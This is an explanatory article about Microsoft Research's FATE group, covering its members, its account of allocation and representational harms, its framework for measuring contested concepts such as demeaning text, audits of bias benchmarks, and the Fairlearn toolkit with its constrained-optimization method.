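# The FATE group at Microsoft Research: its work on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI

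## The group's origins, members and account of harm

FATE (Fairness, Accountability, Transparency, and Ethics in AI) is a group at Microsoft Research, the division of Microsoft whose scientists publish in academic journals and at conferences. Its members study how AI systems affect people and institutions. They work mostly on machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following hand-written rules, and on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. The group is based mainly in New York, and a second team formed in Montréal in 2020.

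The group takes a sociotechnical approach, studying AI systems together with the people and institutions that build them, use them and are affected by them. This requires more than computer science. According to Microsoft Research's *FATE* page, the group draws on human-computer interaction, information science, sociology, anthropology, science and technology studies, media studies, political science and law.

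The FATE group in New York probably formed not long before 20 March 2017, when Microsoft Research created the group's page. In an early version of the page, Microsoft Research called FATE "a new group" and advertised for a postdoctoral researcher to start that July. On the Montréal page, which dates from 29 May 2020, Microsoft Research described another new team, with projects on responsible text generation, online toxicity and addiction, and harms in information systems such as search engines. The Montréal researchers also worked closely with product groups, including Bing, Office and Xbox.

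### The members and the neighbouring team

Hanna Wallach works on evaluating and measuring AI systems. Her interests also include computational social science, the use of computing to study society (Wallach, 2025). Jenn Wortman Vaughan started in machine learning theory and now studies how people understand and use models, including whether explanations of a model's output help them. Miro Dudík designs learning algorithms, some of which went into Fairlearn, a toolkit for assessing and improving fairness. Solon Barocas writes on fairness, on accountability in automated decisions and on what companies can infer about people from data. He also co-wrote the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*. Kate Crawford studies the politics and social costs of AI.

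The two best-known Montréal researchers approach the subject through language and social media. According to Microsoft Research, Alexandra Olteanu works on rigor in AI research and on systems that behave in human-like ways. Su Lin Blodgett studies the social effects of language technology and has a background in computational sociolinguistics, which uses software to study how language varies between groups of speakers.

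Outsiders easily confuse FATE with the Sociotechnical Alignment Center (STAC), partly because Wallach belongs to both. She founded STAC within Microsoft Research in 2022. Its *STAC* page describes a team of researchers, applied scientists and linguists whose main job is to measure the risks, capabilities and performance of AI systems, and who apply their research with partners inside the company. FATE studies a wider range of questions and has a less fixed task. The staffing reflects this difference. In February 2026 Microsoft Research listed ten STAC members, most of them applied scientists, and listed Barocas, Wortman Vaughan, Olteanu and Blodgett separately as collaborators.

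FATE's listed membership shrank during the same months. Microsoft Research listed eleven people in December 2025. By February 2026 the list had ten, without the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova. The latest version, modified on 6 May 2026, no longer includes Olteanu or Blodgett and has eight people: Barocas, Crawford, Dudík, Wallach, Wortman Vaughan, Agathe Balayn, Wesley Deng and Darya Moldavskaya.

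Blodgett has left Microsoft. ACM FAccT (2026), the field's main conference, gives Blodgett's affiliation as Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal, and Mila lists Blodgett as an independent visiting researcher. It is less clear whether Olteanu has left. A June 2026 paper also gives her affiliation as Mila, but she already held an associate post there while working for Microsoft, and in November 2026 Mila still described her as a principal researcher at Microsoft Research.

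These two were the only people Microsoft Research listed on the Montréal team in December 2025, and the team's page address now leads to the general FATE text. It is unclear whether the team has closed. Microsoft Research still named FATE among the Montréal lab's research areas in November 2026, and the company has not announced a closure in any of these places. The New York group was still hiring. Microsoft Research's *PostDoc Researcher-FATE* (2026) advertised one or more two-year posts to begin that July.

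### The FAccT conference

Members of the group also helped build the conference where much of this research appears. Data & Society, a research institute in New York, names Barocas as a co-founder of the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). The conference first met in New York in 2018 as FAT*, and the organizers changed the name to FAccT after the 2020 meeting.

Microsoft researchers did a good share of the early work of running the ACM FAccT conference. The conference lists danah boyd, of Microsoft Research and Data & Society, as a general chair of the 2019 meeting and Fernando Diaz, of Microsoft Research Montréal, as a program co-chair. Olteanu co-chaired the tutorials that year, and Wortman Vaughan reviewed papers. Timnit Gebru, then also at Microsoft Research, sat on the executive committee with Barocas, whom the conference listed under Cornell University.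 Olteanu later co-chaired the 2024 program and, according to Microsoft Research, has served on the steering committee longer than anyone else. Blodgett was one of three general chairs of the 2026 conference in Montréal.

FAccT is not a Microsoft conference, despite the group's involvement. Wortman Vaughan was the only person from Microsoft on the eight-member 2026 executive committee, and the 2019 committees drew on dozens of universities. The group has influenced the conference through a few people who kept volunteering.

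### Three kinds of harm

Crawford pointed out in a December 2017 keynote at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, that engineers often use "bias" in a narrow statistical sense, to mean an error in estimation or a lopsided sample. She then described two kinds of harm that this sense leaves out (Gizmodo, 2017). The distinction between them comes from *The Problem with Bias*, a paper that Barocas, Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Wallach presented the same year. Harini Suresh and John Guttag credit the four with the distinction and build on it in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019).

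An allocation harm occurs when a system unfairly withholds an opportunity or resource from some people. ImpactPro, a product of the health company Optum, helped American hospitals choose patients for a program of extra care. It ranked patients by the predicted cost of their care, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But less is spent on people with poor access to doctors, even when they are just as sick. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019 that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, so many who needed the extra care did not get it.

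A representational harm occurs when a system stereotypes, demeans or erases a social group. In 2015, for example, a Google Photos user discovered that the app had labelled pictures of his Black friends as gorillas. Nobody lost a loan or a job because of the label, so an audit of who received such things would not have detected the harm. The 2017 distinction mattered because much of the technical work on fairness at the time compared decision rates between groups, which could not reveal harms that involved no decision.

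Later writers, several of them at Microsoft, added quality-of-service harm, where a system works less well for one group than for another. The standard example comes from the first FAccT meeting, where Joy Buolamwini and Gebru presented tests of software from three companies, including Microsoft, that guesses a person's gender from a photograph of their face. The error rate reached 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men.

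One system can do all three kinds of harm, and representational harm has proved the hardest to define. Its effects are slow and spread across a whole society. In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied only image-tagging software, but still had to separate four types of representational harm that people tend to group together as "bias" or "unfairness". Blodgett, Wallach and Barocas were among the co-authors.

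Earlier definitions of erasure, one type of harm, referred to a group's lack of adequate representation but didn't specify what would count as adequate. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, by Liu, Goel and colleagues including Olteanu and Blodgett (2026), proposes that an evaluator should specify six things before calling an output an erasure. For example, the evaluator would specify them before deciding whether an AI system's meeting summary erases an employee by leaving out what they contributed.

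- The target is whoever or whatever has gone missing, here the employee's contribution.
- The object of analysis is the summary.
- The base knowledge is what the summary ought to reflect, here the meeting itself. A summarizer does not erase a fact that nobody mentioned.
- The alternative is a better summary, one that credits everybody.
- The background conditions are the social or historical patterns that make the alternative better, for instance a habit of overlooking women's work.
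- The de-emphasis is the way the target loses prominence in the actual summary compared with the alternative.

The fifth item requires some unjust pattern in the background, without which an omission is not a harm. Evaluators with different views of history can therefore disagree about whether the same summary does harm. Liu and colleagues accept this. Their definition leaves the judgment to evaluators but requires them to write it down so that others can dispute it.

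### Whether to build the system at all

All three categories describe what a system does once it exists. Barocas and three researchers at Princeton University considered the prior question of whether a system should be built at all. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues that, for one large class of systems, the default should be not to build them.

They call the class predictive optimization. It covers systems that use machine learning, predict a person's future outcome, and inform a decision about that person. In college admissions, for example, a model that forecasts each applicant's first-year grades and admits those with the best forecasts meets all three conditions. A fixed rule that admits everyone above a certain test score falls outside the class because it involves no machine learning. So does a model that imitates past admissions officers,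 because it does not predict the future, and a model that ranks high schools by how well their pupils will do at college, because it makes no decision about an individual.

The appeal of such systems is that they seem to take the politics out of a decision: the policy is whatever predicts best. Vendors promise accuracy, fairness and lower costs. Wang and colleagues argue that the systems fail on exactly these promises, for seven reasons that better engineering cannot easily remove:

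- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A court that sets high bail because it expects a defendant to reoffend can make reoffending more likely.
- Developers often cannot measure what they care about, so they predict a stand-in, as ImpactPro did with costs.
- The data may come from somewhere unlike the place of use. The developers of the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk tool, drew on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. Some courts that use it have a rate of violent reoffending more than ten times lower than in those data, and so they detain too many people.
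- Some futures are hard to predict by any method. The health software company Epic claimed a score of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis predictor, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Outside researchers measured 0.63.
- Performance differs between groups, and equalizing the statistics can leave the underlying inequality in place.
- People need a way to contest decisions, and providing one eats up the savings. A Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud wrongly accused 30,000 parents, who had no effective recourse, and the cabinet resigned in the fallout.
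- People adapt to the rule. One proposed score for allocating donated kidneys would have rewarded patients whose kidneys failed early.

The four researchers reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and found 47 applications that fit their definition. They picked eight consequential ones for close study, including ImpactPro, the COMPAS tool for pretrial decisions, HireVue's hiring software and a tool that screens families for child maltreatment in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. They report concrete or partial evidence of every flaw in every case. Critics currently have to show that a tool is harmful, and the researchers conclude that developers should instead have to show that it is not before anyone deploys it.

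This is strong evidence that the problems are common, but weaker evidence about predictive optimization as a whole. The team chose the eight cases for their importance and assembled the seven objections from past controversies, so some of the close fit between them is to be expected. "Partial" evidence also covers cases where the developer disclosed too little for anyone to check.

The best reply is that a list of a tool's defects, however long, does not show that the tool does worse than the clerk or judge it would replace. Somebody has to decide which defendants to release and which families to investigate, and the older methods have flaws too. Human judgment is inconsistent and often biased. Bureaucratic rules tend to be crude, and officials rarely test whether they work. A poverty threshold is a stand-in for need, just as a hospital bill is.

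Wang and colleagues discuss this case for prediction. They point out that simple formulas that a person can work out by hand match machine learning on a range of tasks, and that officials could test ordinary rules if they chose to. They also respond to the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who argue that many policy problems need only a forecast, just as deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast of rain. Wang and colleagues found no real application of that kind, since each one also required knowing what the intervention would do. These are good points against the strongest claims for prediction, but they don't settle the comparison, and its result probably differs between bail and student advising.

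Amanda Coston and Anna Kawakami (2022) take a less sweeping approach in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*. They would have developers work through a set of questions about each proposed tool, chiefly whether it predicts what it is supposed to predict, and record the answers. Barocas and his co-authors want something similar in practice, since they also supply a list of questions and would let a developer with good answers proceed. The main disagreement is over what should happen when the answers are missing. Barocas and his co-authors would stop the project, which seems the better default where a wrong prediction can put someone in jail.

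Wang and colleagues have since softened their main claim. They called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate" in the 2023 draft. In the abstract of the journal version (Wang et al., 2024), they write that the concerns "cause it to fail on its own terms", which an opponent can test against a tool's results.

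## How the group measures contested concepts

ImpactPro, the hospital tool, went wrong because it treated cost as a measure of sickness. Much of the group's research is about mistakes like this one. Nobody can directly observe a patient's need for care, a teacher's effectiveness, a defendant's risk of reoffending, the fairness of an algorithm or a language model's skill at reasoning. Researchers have to infer these from things they can observe, and people often disagree about what these terms mean.

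The group's approach to this problem goes back to *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), a paper by Abigail Jacobs (University of Michigan) and Wallach that appeared at FAccT in 2021. Social scientists, who have measured things like political ideology for decades, keep an idea separate from the procedure used to measure it and gather evidence that the two match. Jacobs and Wallach argue that computer scientists tend to treat the two as the same thing, and that many of the harms discussed in the fairness literature come from mismatches between them.

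One of the group's examples is COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants. Its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. That definition counts wrongful arrests and leaves out crimes that lead to no arrest, so a tool could predict arrests perfectly and still predict crime poorly. Another example is software that scores teachers by their pupils' test results. One respected teacher in New York City received 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching ability rarely changes that fast, so the score was probably measuring something else.

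Fairness is even harder to measure, because people hold conflicting ideas of it. Journalists found that COMPAS wrongly scored Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe, its developer, replied that Black and white defendants with high-risk scores reoffended at the same rate. A tool generally cannot satisfy both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose that 50 of 100 people reoffend in one group and 20 of 100 in another, and that in each group a tool flags 80 percent of those who reoffend and 20 percent of those who don't. The error rates are equal, but in the first group the tool flags 40 people correctly and 10 wrongly, so a flag is right 80 percent of the time. In the second group it flags 16 correctly and 16 wrongly, so a flag is right only half the time.

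Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the two sides were arguing about values, and that the mathematics hid this from the defendants with the most at stake.

### From an idea to a number

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, extend the approach to generative AI, systems that produce text, images or other content. They adapt a framework from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier with four levels: the background concept, the systematized concept, the measurement instruments and the measurements. Their main example is a team that wants to measure how much text a chatbot produces that demeans social groups. Such text is one kind of representational harm.

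The background concept is everything that anyone might mean by demeaning text, about any group. In a step called systematization, the team narrows this concept and might choose three groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and a definition that mentions dehumanizing associations and threats to people's dignity. This definition is still too vague to use for counting demeaning texts, so the team looks for observable signs in linguistics and social psychology. It finds that researchers often identify such text by particular patterns, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease.

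Each pattern becomes an indicator, a variable equal to the number of times the pattern occurs in one output. The team also has to specify how to combine the indicators, and here it adds them. The explicit definition, the indicators and the rule for combining them make up the systematized concept.

The team then builds its measurement instruments, a step called operationalization. If it asks people to count the patterns, it has to decide whom to ask. Sociolinguists can spot linguistic patterns, members of the groups know what demeans them, and crowdworkers are cheap to hire but need more training. The team also needs to give the annotators written guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and to have a procedure for adding up their counts.

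In the application step, the team uses these instruments on real outputs. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| Output | Animal | Object | Disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| All four | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

The total of six depends on disputable choices. For example, adding the counts treats every occurrence as equally bad, but a reader might think it worse to compare people to a disease than to furniture. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, proposed a classifier that gives yes-or-no labels. If it gave one label per output, it would flag A, C and D but not show that A has three occurrences and C has one.

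Wallach and colleagues want people to be able to argue about the definition without reading code. A disability advocate can object to a list of patterns much more easily than to a trained classifier. This seems to me the framework's most useful feature in practice, because the people with the most relevant experience are often not engineers.

The choice of outputs matters too. A team that wants to know what ordinary users will see should sample from everyday use, while one building defences may prefer outputs from deliberate attacks. A new chatbot has no users to sample from, and replaying prompts from an older chatbot doesn't solve this, because what people type depends on the replies they have just received. Developers increasingly simulate users instead, but then they have to check that the simulated users behave like real ones.

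### Seven lenses of validity

In the remaining step, interrogation, the team checks whether the measurements are valid. There is no answer key for demeaning text, so the team has to collect several kinds of evidence. Wallach and colleagues list seven, which they call lenses.

- Face validity is whether the definition and the results look reasonable. A colleague might notice that none of the patterns covers slurs.
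- Content validity is whether the definition covers the important parts of the idea, and whether the instruments follow the definition. People with disabilities might point out that the list leaves out calling them "inspirational". An auditor might find a bug that drops the disease column, which would lower the total from six to five.
- Convergent validity is whether the results agree with those of other, already validated instruments. If a validated classifier for the same patterns found only two occurrences, the annotators' six would need explaining.
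- Discriminant validity is whether the results differ from measurements of something else. Demeaning text is often hostile, so some overlap with a hostility score is natural. If the two scores were almost identical, the annotators might just be counting rudeness.
- Predictive validity is whether the results predict something related that the indicators leave out. Demeaning text often follows prompts that mention the group in question, so a high count should help to predict such a mention.
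- Hypothesis validity is whether the results bear out what people already know. If demeaning text is a common source of complaints, outputs with high counts should attract more of them.
- Consequential validity concerns what happens when people make and use the measurements. A company that blocked every output with a count above zero might also block help for a disabled user who wants to write about insults they have faced.

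When a measurement gives a bad result, it is often unclear whether the problem lies in the definition or the instrument. The team can then keep the definition and try a different instrument. If the problem goes away, it probably came from the original instrument.

Wallach and colleagues admit that there is no definitive answer to how much validity is enough, except that high-stakes uses need more. A team also has to repeat the validity checks when it uses a measurement instrument in a new setting.

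### What the group found in research on bias

Members of the group had already applied much of this thinking to their own field. In *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues surveyed all 146 relevant papers they could find on "bias" in language technology up to May 2020. They compared the harm each paper gave as its motivation with the harm its technique could measure or reduce.

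The papers' motivations often didn't match their techniques. Thirty papers gave allocation harms, such as unfair hiring, as a motivation, but only four proposed a technique that dealt with them. Many papers measured stereotypes and speculated that these would later affect tasks such as résumé screening, without testing whether they did. About 16 percent of the papers had only a vague motivation or none, and 32 percent gave no apparent ethical reason for their concern, often focusing on the system's performance instead.

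Papers also used the same words for different things. "Racial bias" could refer to how a system represents people, as when a model associated African American names with unpleasant words, or to how it treats what they write, as when a toxicity detector rated tweets in African American English as more offensive. Blodgett and colleagues recommended that researchers explain which behaviour is harmful, to whom and why. They also recommended drawing on research about language and social hierarchy and working with the communities affected.

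The following year, a partly different team audited four benchmarks, which are standard sets of test items for comparing systems, in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021). StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs use pairs of sentences, only one of which is meant to express a stereotype, and record which one a language model rates as more probable. A model gets the ideal score if it rates the stereotype as more probable half the time. WinoBias and Winogender test whether a system links pronouns to occupations in stereotyped ways, for instance by matching "she" to the nurse.

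The title of "Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon" comes from a StereoSet item about race. The item begins with a sentence about liking Norwegian salmon, then tests whether a model rates an exchange student as more likely to star in art shows or on the football team. It's hard to tell what racial stereotype this could reveal. A CrowS-Pairs item compares "Vince was poor so he had very little money" with a version in which Vince is rich. A model may prefer the first version only because being poor means having little money.

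Four of the researchers labelled random samples of 100 tests, and all 120 from Winogender. They estimated how many pairs had none of the problems they had identified, and how many had none or only basic ones such as spelling mistakes.

| Benchmark | Pairs in full set | No problems | None or only basic ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, within a sentence | 2,106 | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, between sentences | 2,123 | 0% | 9% |
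| CrowS-Pairs | 1,508 | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, solvable by grammar | 792 | 38% | 48% |
| WinoBias, needs world knowledge | 792 | 22% | 28% |
| Winogender | 120 | 58% | 59% |

The last column suggests that proofreading would not be enough to fix StereoSet or CrowS-Pairs, because most of their items have deeper faults, such as comparing an ethnic group with an occupation. The scoring is also flawed. A model with the ideal score of 50 percent may still produce many stereotypes, and for some pairs a good model should assign both sentences a very low probability.

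A benchmark with many flawed items can still rank models roughly correctly if the flaws are random, so the audit doesn't prove that the rankings are wrong. But some of the flaws were systematic. StereoSet consistently used countries to test for racial stereotypes, and CrowS-Pairs replaced "poor" with "white" 18 times. The benchmarks' developers would need to show that such patterns don't affect the scores.

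Four years after the criticism, Wallach and colleagues still described StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs as widely used. They identified the lack of a precise definition of a stereotype as one source of the benchmarks' problems, because crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a factually true generalization counts as one. Doubts about validity have since become common in discussions of AI benchmarks generally, and *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) uses the four-level framework to explain them.

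### Human-likeness and rigor

More recent work also defines the concepts behind newer concerns. Many people worry that human-like chatbots will mislead users or make them emotionally dependent. In *Dehumanizing Machines*, Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) examined what makes text seem human-like and how developers might change it. They reviewed 20 papers and found that the proposed remedies were mostly vague. Of the 11 papers that suggested changes to a system's output, only five had tested whether the changes made it seem less human.

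They then showed 700 chatbot outputs to 350 people in the United States. Each person highlighted anything human-like in four outputs and rewrote them to seem less human-like. Two people saw each output, and at least one of them found something human-like in about 80 percent of the outputs. The most common impression was of feelings or opinions (46 percent), followed by social skills (42), cognitive abilities (40), a sense of self (38) and physical actions (18). Some participants found mistakes human-like because they expected machines not to make any.

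The researchers compiled 28 types of change from the papers and rewrites. Thirteen of these types came only from the participants. Examples include removing "I think" and removing unrequested advice. Some of the changes conflict. Participants deleted "maybe" from some answers because doubt seemed human, but added hedges to others so that the system would not seem to hold an opinion. Other changes failed. One person changed a chatbot's claim to have been a young teenager from 2008 to 2012 into a claim to have been "a young AI" in those years, which still implied that the chatbot had once been young.

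The 80 percent figure probably overestimates what users notice, because the task told people to look for human-like wording and one vote out of two was enough. The list of changes is more useful, although Cheng and colleagues did not test whether the rewrites worked. They also expect the concept to shift. One participant remarked that "I" is inherently human but might not always be.

AI researchers usually call work rigorous if its methods are sound, for instance if it includes enough comparisons and the right statistics. *Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should also make explicit and justify five other things: their background knowledge, the values that shape the work, their concepts, how they report findings and what they conclude from them. Good statistics can't make a project rigorous if it tries to detect criminality from photographs of faces,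 because its starting assumption is baseless.

Measurements of "hallucination" depend on how the concept is defined. Researchers have used the word for output that is nonsensical, factually wrong, absent from the input or absent from the training data. If a model summarizes a report and adds a true fact that the report didn't mention, evaluators using different definitions would disagree about whether it hallucinated. Their published rates for the same model could therefore differ widely.

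One objection is that validity already covers all of this. Olteanu and colleagues reply that a system can faithfully measure a concept as its developers defined it while other people reject the definition. This reply is only partly convincing, because content validity already addresses contested definitions. Their stronger point is that some mistakes, like the one about faces, happen before anyone starts to measure.

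*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) divides rigor more simply, into conceptual, epistemic and operational kinds. It also points out that AI systems have become remarkably capable even though researchers understand little about how they work. This is a problem for the view that the field needs clear concepts to advance. It is less of a problem for Olteanu and colleagues, who worry mainly about what researchers can justifiably claim about the systems they have built.

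### Objections to the approach

Wallach and colleagues discuss six objections that they have heard in conversation. The most serious is that current evaluations are flawed but work well enough. They answer that people now use generative AI in so many settings that "well enough" no longer suffices, and that a shared process would make results easier to compare. This answer shows that there is a problem, but not that their framework solves it. The paper doesn't test whether teams that use the framework make better product decisions than teams that don't. Wallach and colleagues also concede that better measurements don't automatically lead to better systems or policies.

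The paper has better answers to the technical objections. An instrument can match labelled data and still be flawed, although some engineers consider that check sufficient. The labels may themselves rest on a poor definition, and high accuracy can hide other problems. The paper cites a 2022 finding that language models' scores on numerical reasoning correlated with how often particular numbers appeared in their training data. The scores therefore partly reflected familiarity with those numbers, which is a failure of discriminant validity.

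Even a question as technical as whether a model copies its training data depends on human choices, though other engineers say that testing AI isn't social science. Someone has to decide whether 30 matching tokens (words or pieces of words) count as copying or whether it takes 50, and whether a translation counts. These decisions could matter in a copyright dispute.

The remaining objections are about effort. One is that engineers already think about their assumptions, to which Wallach and colleagues reply that the framework "shouldn't be a heavy lift". Another is that some teams have no time or money for social scientists, to which they reply that consulting them is optional, though wise when the stakes are high. They agree that getting the whole field to change would take a lot of work. I think they understate the work for a single team. Jacobs and Wallach had acknowledged that checking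 validity can be time-consuming, and the demeaning-text example alone requires annotators, guidelines, pilot studies and seven kinds of evidence. A small company could reasonably reserve the full process for its riskiest products.

A more philosophical objection is that instruments partly create what they measure. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) argues that benchmarks shape what models appear to be. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) describes how this can become circular. A benchmark is based on a theory of some ability, developers build systems that do well on it, and the high scores then seem to confirm that the systems have the ability.

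Jacobs and Wallach accepted much of this from the start. They quote a historian who says measures "create society", and they describe how the teacher scores led schools to teach to the test. Consequential validity is partly meant to catch such effects. Several other kinds of validity also rely on evidence from outside the instrument, which should help reduce the circularity.

Validity tests may not help when a whole field shares the same mistaken assumption. Scores from COMPAS would probably agree with those from other tools that treat arrests as crimes, and this would look like convergent validity. Jacobs and Wallach warn of this problem. The best protection is probably to involve people who don't share the assumption, which is easier once the definition is written down.

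Johnson proposes describing the values a model expresses instead of grading it against a single standard. One method compares the spread of a model's answers with that of people's answers to the World Values Survey, an international poll, which avoids declaring one country's values correct. But the evaluator must still choose the survey questions, word the prompts and decide how to score the replies, and Johnson accepts that such choices influence the result. These choices need the same scrutiny as those behind a count of demeaning text.

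## Tools for people who build AI systems

By 2018 computer scientists had published many algorithms for making machine learning fairer, but they had rarely asked product teams what they needed. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Vaughan and colleagues, including Dudík and Wallach, studied the needs of practitioners, the people who design, build, test or manage AI products. They interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at 10 major companies, then ran an anonymous survey and analyzed 267 responses.

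Only 21 percent of respondents said their team prioritized fairness "a lot" or "a great deal", and 36 percent said "not at all". Among those asked whether their team had ever found a possible fairness problem in its product, 49 percent said yes. Of the rest, 80 percent suspected there might be problems the team had missed. One engineer looked for problems by releasing the model, after which "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online".

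Academic researchers mostly took the data as given and tried to correct the model. Practitioners tended to start with the data. Among those whose teams had tried to fix a problem, 73 percent had collected more data, but practitioners often didn't know what to collect. A developer of image-captioning software could recognize Beyoncé, but not the Taiwanese celebrities whose pictures the system needed. Teams also often lacked the information that auditing methods require, such as each user's race or gender. Of those asked, 70 percent said that tools that work without this information would be very or extremely useful.

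Some of the best fixes did not require an algorithm. For example, one team's software kept labelling female doctors as nurses, so the team replaced the labels "doctor" and "nurse" with "healthcare professional".

The survey percentages are not reliable estimates for the whole industry. Holstein and colleagues recruited through personal contacts and social media, and for the interviews they sought out teams that had received bad press. The people they interviewed were probably more concerned about fairness than most.

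### Fairlearn

Fairlearn, a free software library for Python, began as a Microsoft project in May 2018. Weerts, Dudík and colleagues (2023) explain in *Fairlearn* that it helps users assess and reduce unfairness. To assess a model, the user supplies the true outcomes, the model's predictions and each person's group, and chooses a measure such as the error rate. Fairlearn calculates the measure for each group and the gap between groups.

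Demographic parity requires a system to select members of different groups at the same rate. If a bank's model approves 60 percent of loan applicants from group A and 40 percent from group B, it misses parity by 20 percentage points. If the groups are the same size, the overall approval rate is 50 percent, so group A's rate is 10 points above it and group B's is 10 points below.

One of Fairlearn's methods for closing such a gap comes from Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, whose co-authors include Dudík and Wallach. The user supplies past cases, an ordinary learning algorithm and a limit on the gap. The method looks for the classifier (here, a model that answers yes or no) that makes the fewest errors while staying within the limit:

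minimize error(Q), subject to gapₖ(Q) ≤ cₖ for every k

Q is the classifier, k indexes the constraints and cₖ is the largest gap the user allows. Demographic parity requires two constraints per group, one to keep the group's approval rate from rising too far above the overall rate and one to keep it from falling too far below. With a limit of 2 percentage points, the bank could approve 52 percent of group A and 48 percent of group B.

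Ordinary learning algorithms can't handle constraints like these, so Agarwal and colleagues turn them into penalties. They multiply each excess gap by a weight λₖ, which is never negative, and add the results to the error. Mathematicians call the sum a Lagrangian:

L(Q, λ) = error(Q) + Σₖ λₖ × (gapₖ(Q) − cₖ)

If the weights are too small, the classifier will exceed the limits. The method finds suitable weights through a repeated game. One player sets the weights to maximize L, subject to a cap on their total, and the other chooses a classifier to minimize L. In each round, the first player shifts weight towards the constraints that earlier classifiers broke. The second player converts the new weights into a penalty for each possible answer in each past case, then reruns the ordinary learning algorithm to minimize the total penalty.

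In the bank example, the weights might add a penalty of 0.2 of an error for approving someone from A and subtract the same amount for approving someone from B. A model that only minimized errors would approve anyone with a better than 50 percent chance of repaying. With the weights, the threshold would be 60 percent for people in A and 40 percent for people in B. This assumes that the model has each person's group as an input. Without it, the model can only adjust through related information, such as a postcode.

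The players may never settle on one classifier, because a small change in the weights can switch the learning algorithm from favouring A to favouring B. But over many rounds, the average of their choices approaches a balance in which neither player could gain much by choosing differently. This average is a randomized classifier, which picks one of the trained classifiers at random for each decision.

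Randomly choosing between classifiers for each applicant can equalize approval rates across groups even when no single classifier does. Suppose a bank has one classifier that approves 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B, and another that approves 45 percent of A and 55 percent of B. If the bank uses the first classifier for a random third of applicants and the second for the rest, it approves 50 percent of each group.

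The drawback is that two identical applicants can get different answers, which a bank would struggle to justify to the one it refused. Agarwal and colleagues also offer a version that tries a grid of weights and keeps a single classifier. That classifier may be less accurate or slightly exceed the limit, and the search takes too much computation with more than a few groups.

The researchers prove that the randomized classifier comes close to the lowest error possible within the limits. For most kinds of model, the uncertainty about a group's gap shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of cases from that group. Halving that uncertainty takes four times as many cases, so the guarantee is weakest for small minorities.

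Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on four data sets of between 7,918 and 60,420 people, covering American incomes, COMPAS defendants, law students and the Dutch census. They trained models on three quarters of each set, tested them on the rest and compared the results with three older methods. They aimed for either equal selection rates across groups or "equalized odds", which requires people with the same true outcome to have the same chance of selection whatever their group.

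The new method generally matched or beat the older ones. Most methods greatly reduced the gaps with little loss of accuracy, although the loss was larger on the Dutch data. An older method that adjusts a finished model's cut-offs also brought the gaps close to zero, but it sometimes made more errors, and it can be used only when each person's group is known at the time of the decision.

The method still needs data on each person's group during training, which many of the teams Holstein and colleagues interviewed didn't have. It also can't enforce the standard that Northpointe used to defend COMPAS, that a high-risk score should be right equally often for each group. That standard is measured among the people the classifier flags, and the method requires a set of people that stays fixed while the classifier changes. The method also treats the recorded outcomes as true, so with the COMPAS data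 it equalizes errors in predicting arrests rather than crimes.

Fairlearn has had independent governance since 2021 and is still active. According to Fairlearn's *Frequently asked questions*, version 0.14.0 came out on 8 June 2026, while AIF360, a similar toolkit, had its last release in April 2024. Fairlearn covers allocation and quality-of-service harms but not representational ones, so it offers little to a team worried about what its chatbot says about disabled people. Its developers have not looked at using it on images or text, although its measures work with any classifier's output. It can't determine which correction users should choose.

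### When closing a gap helps nobody

A system can meet a fairness target by treating one group worse without treating any other group better. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "levelling down" and argues that many current fairness measures lead to it.

The bank example shows how it can happen. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, of whom 60 in A and 40 in B would repay, and the model knows exactly who they are. A perfect model would approve those 100 people and fail demographic parity. The bank could restore parity in several ways:

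| Approved in A | Approved in B | Good borrowers refused | Loans to people who default | Total errors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 points |
| 40 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 60 | 60 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The second row is pure levelling down, because 20 people in A lose their loans and nobody in B gains one. But all three ways of restoring parity produce the same number of errors and the same gap, so a method that uses only those two numbers gives no basis for choosing among them. Agarwal and colleagues' main charts plot total error against the size of the gap, so they also don't show who gained or lost.

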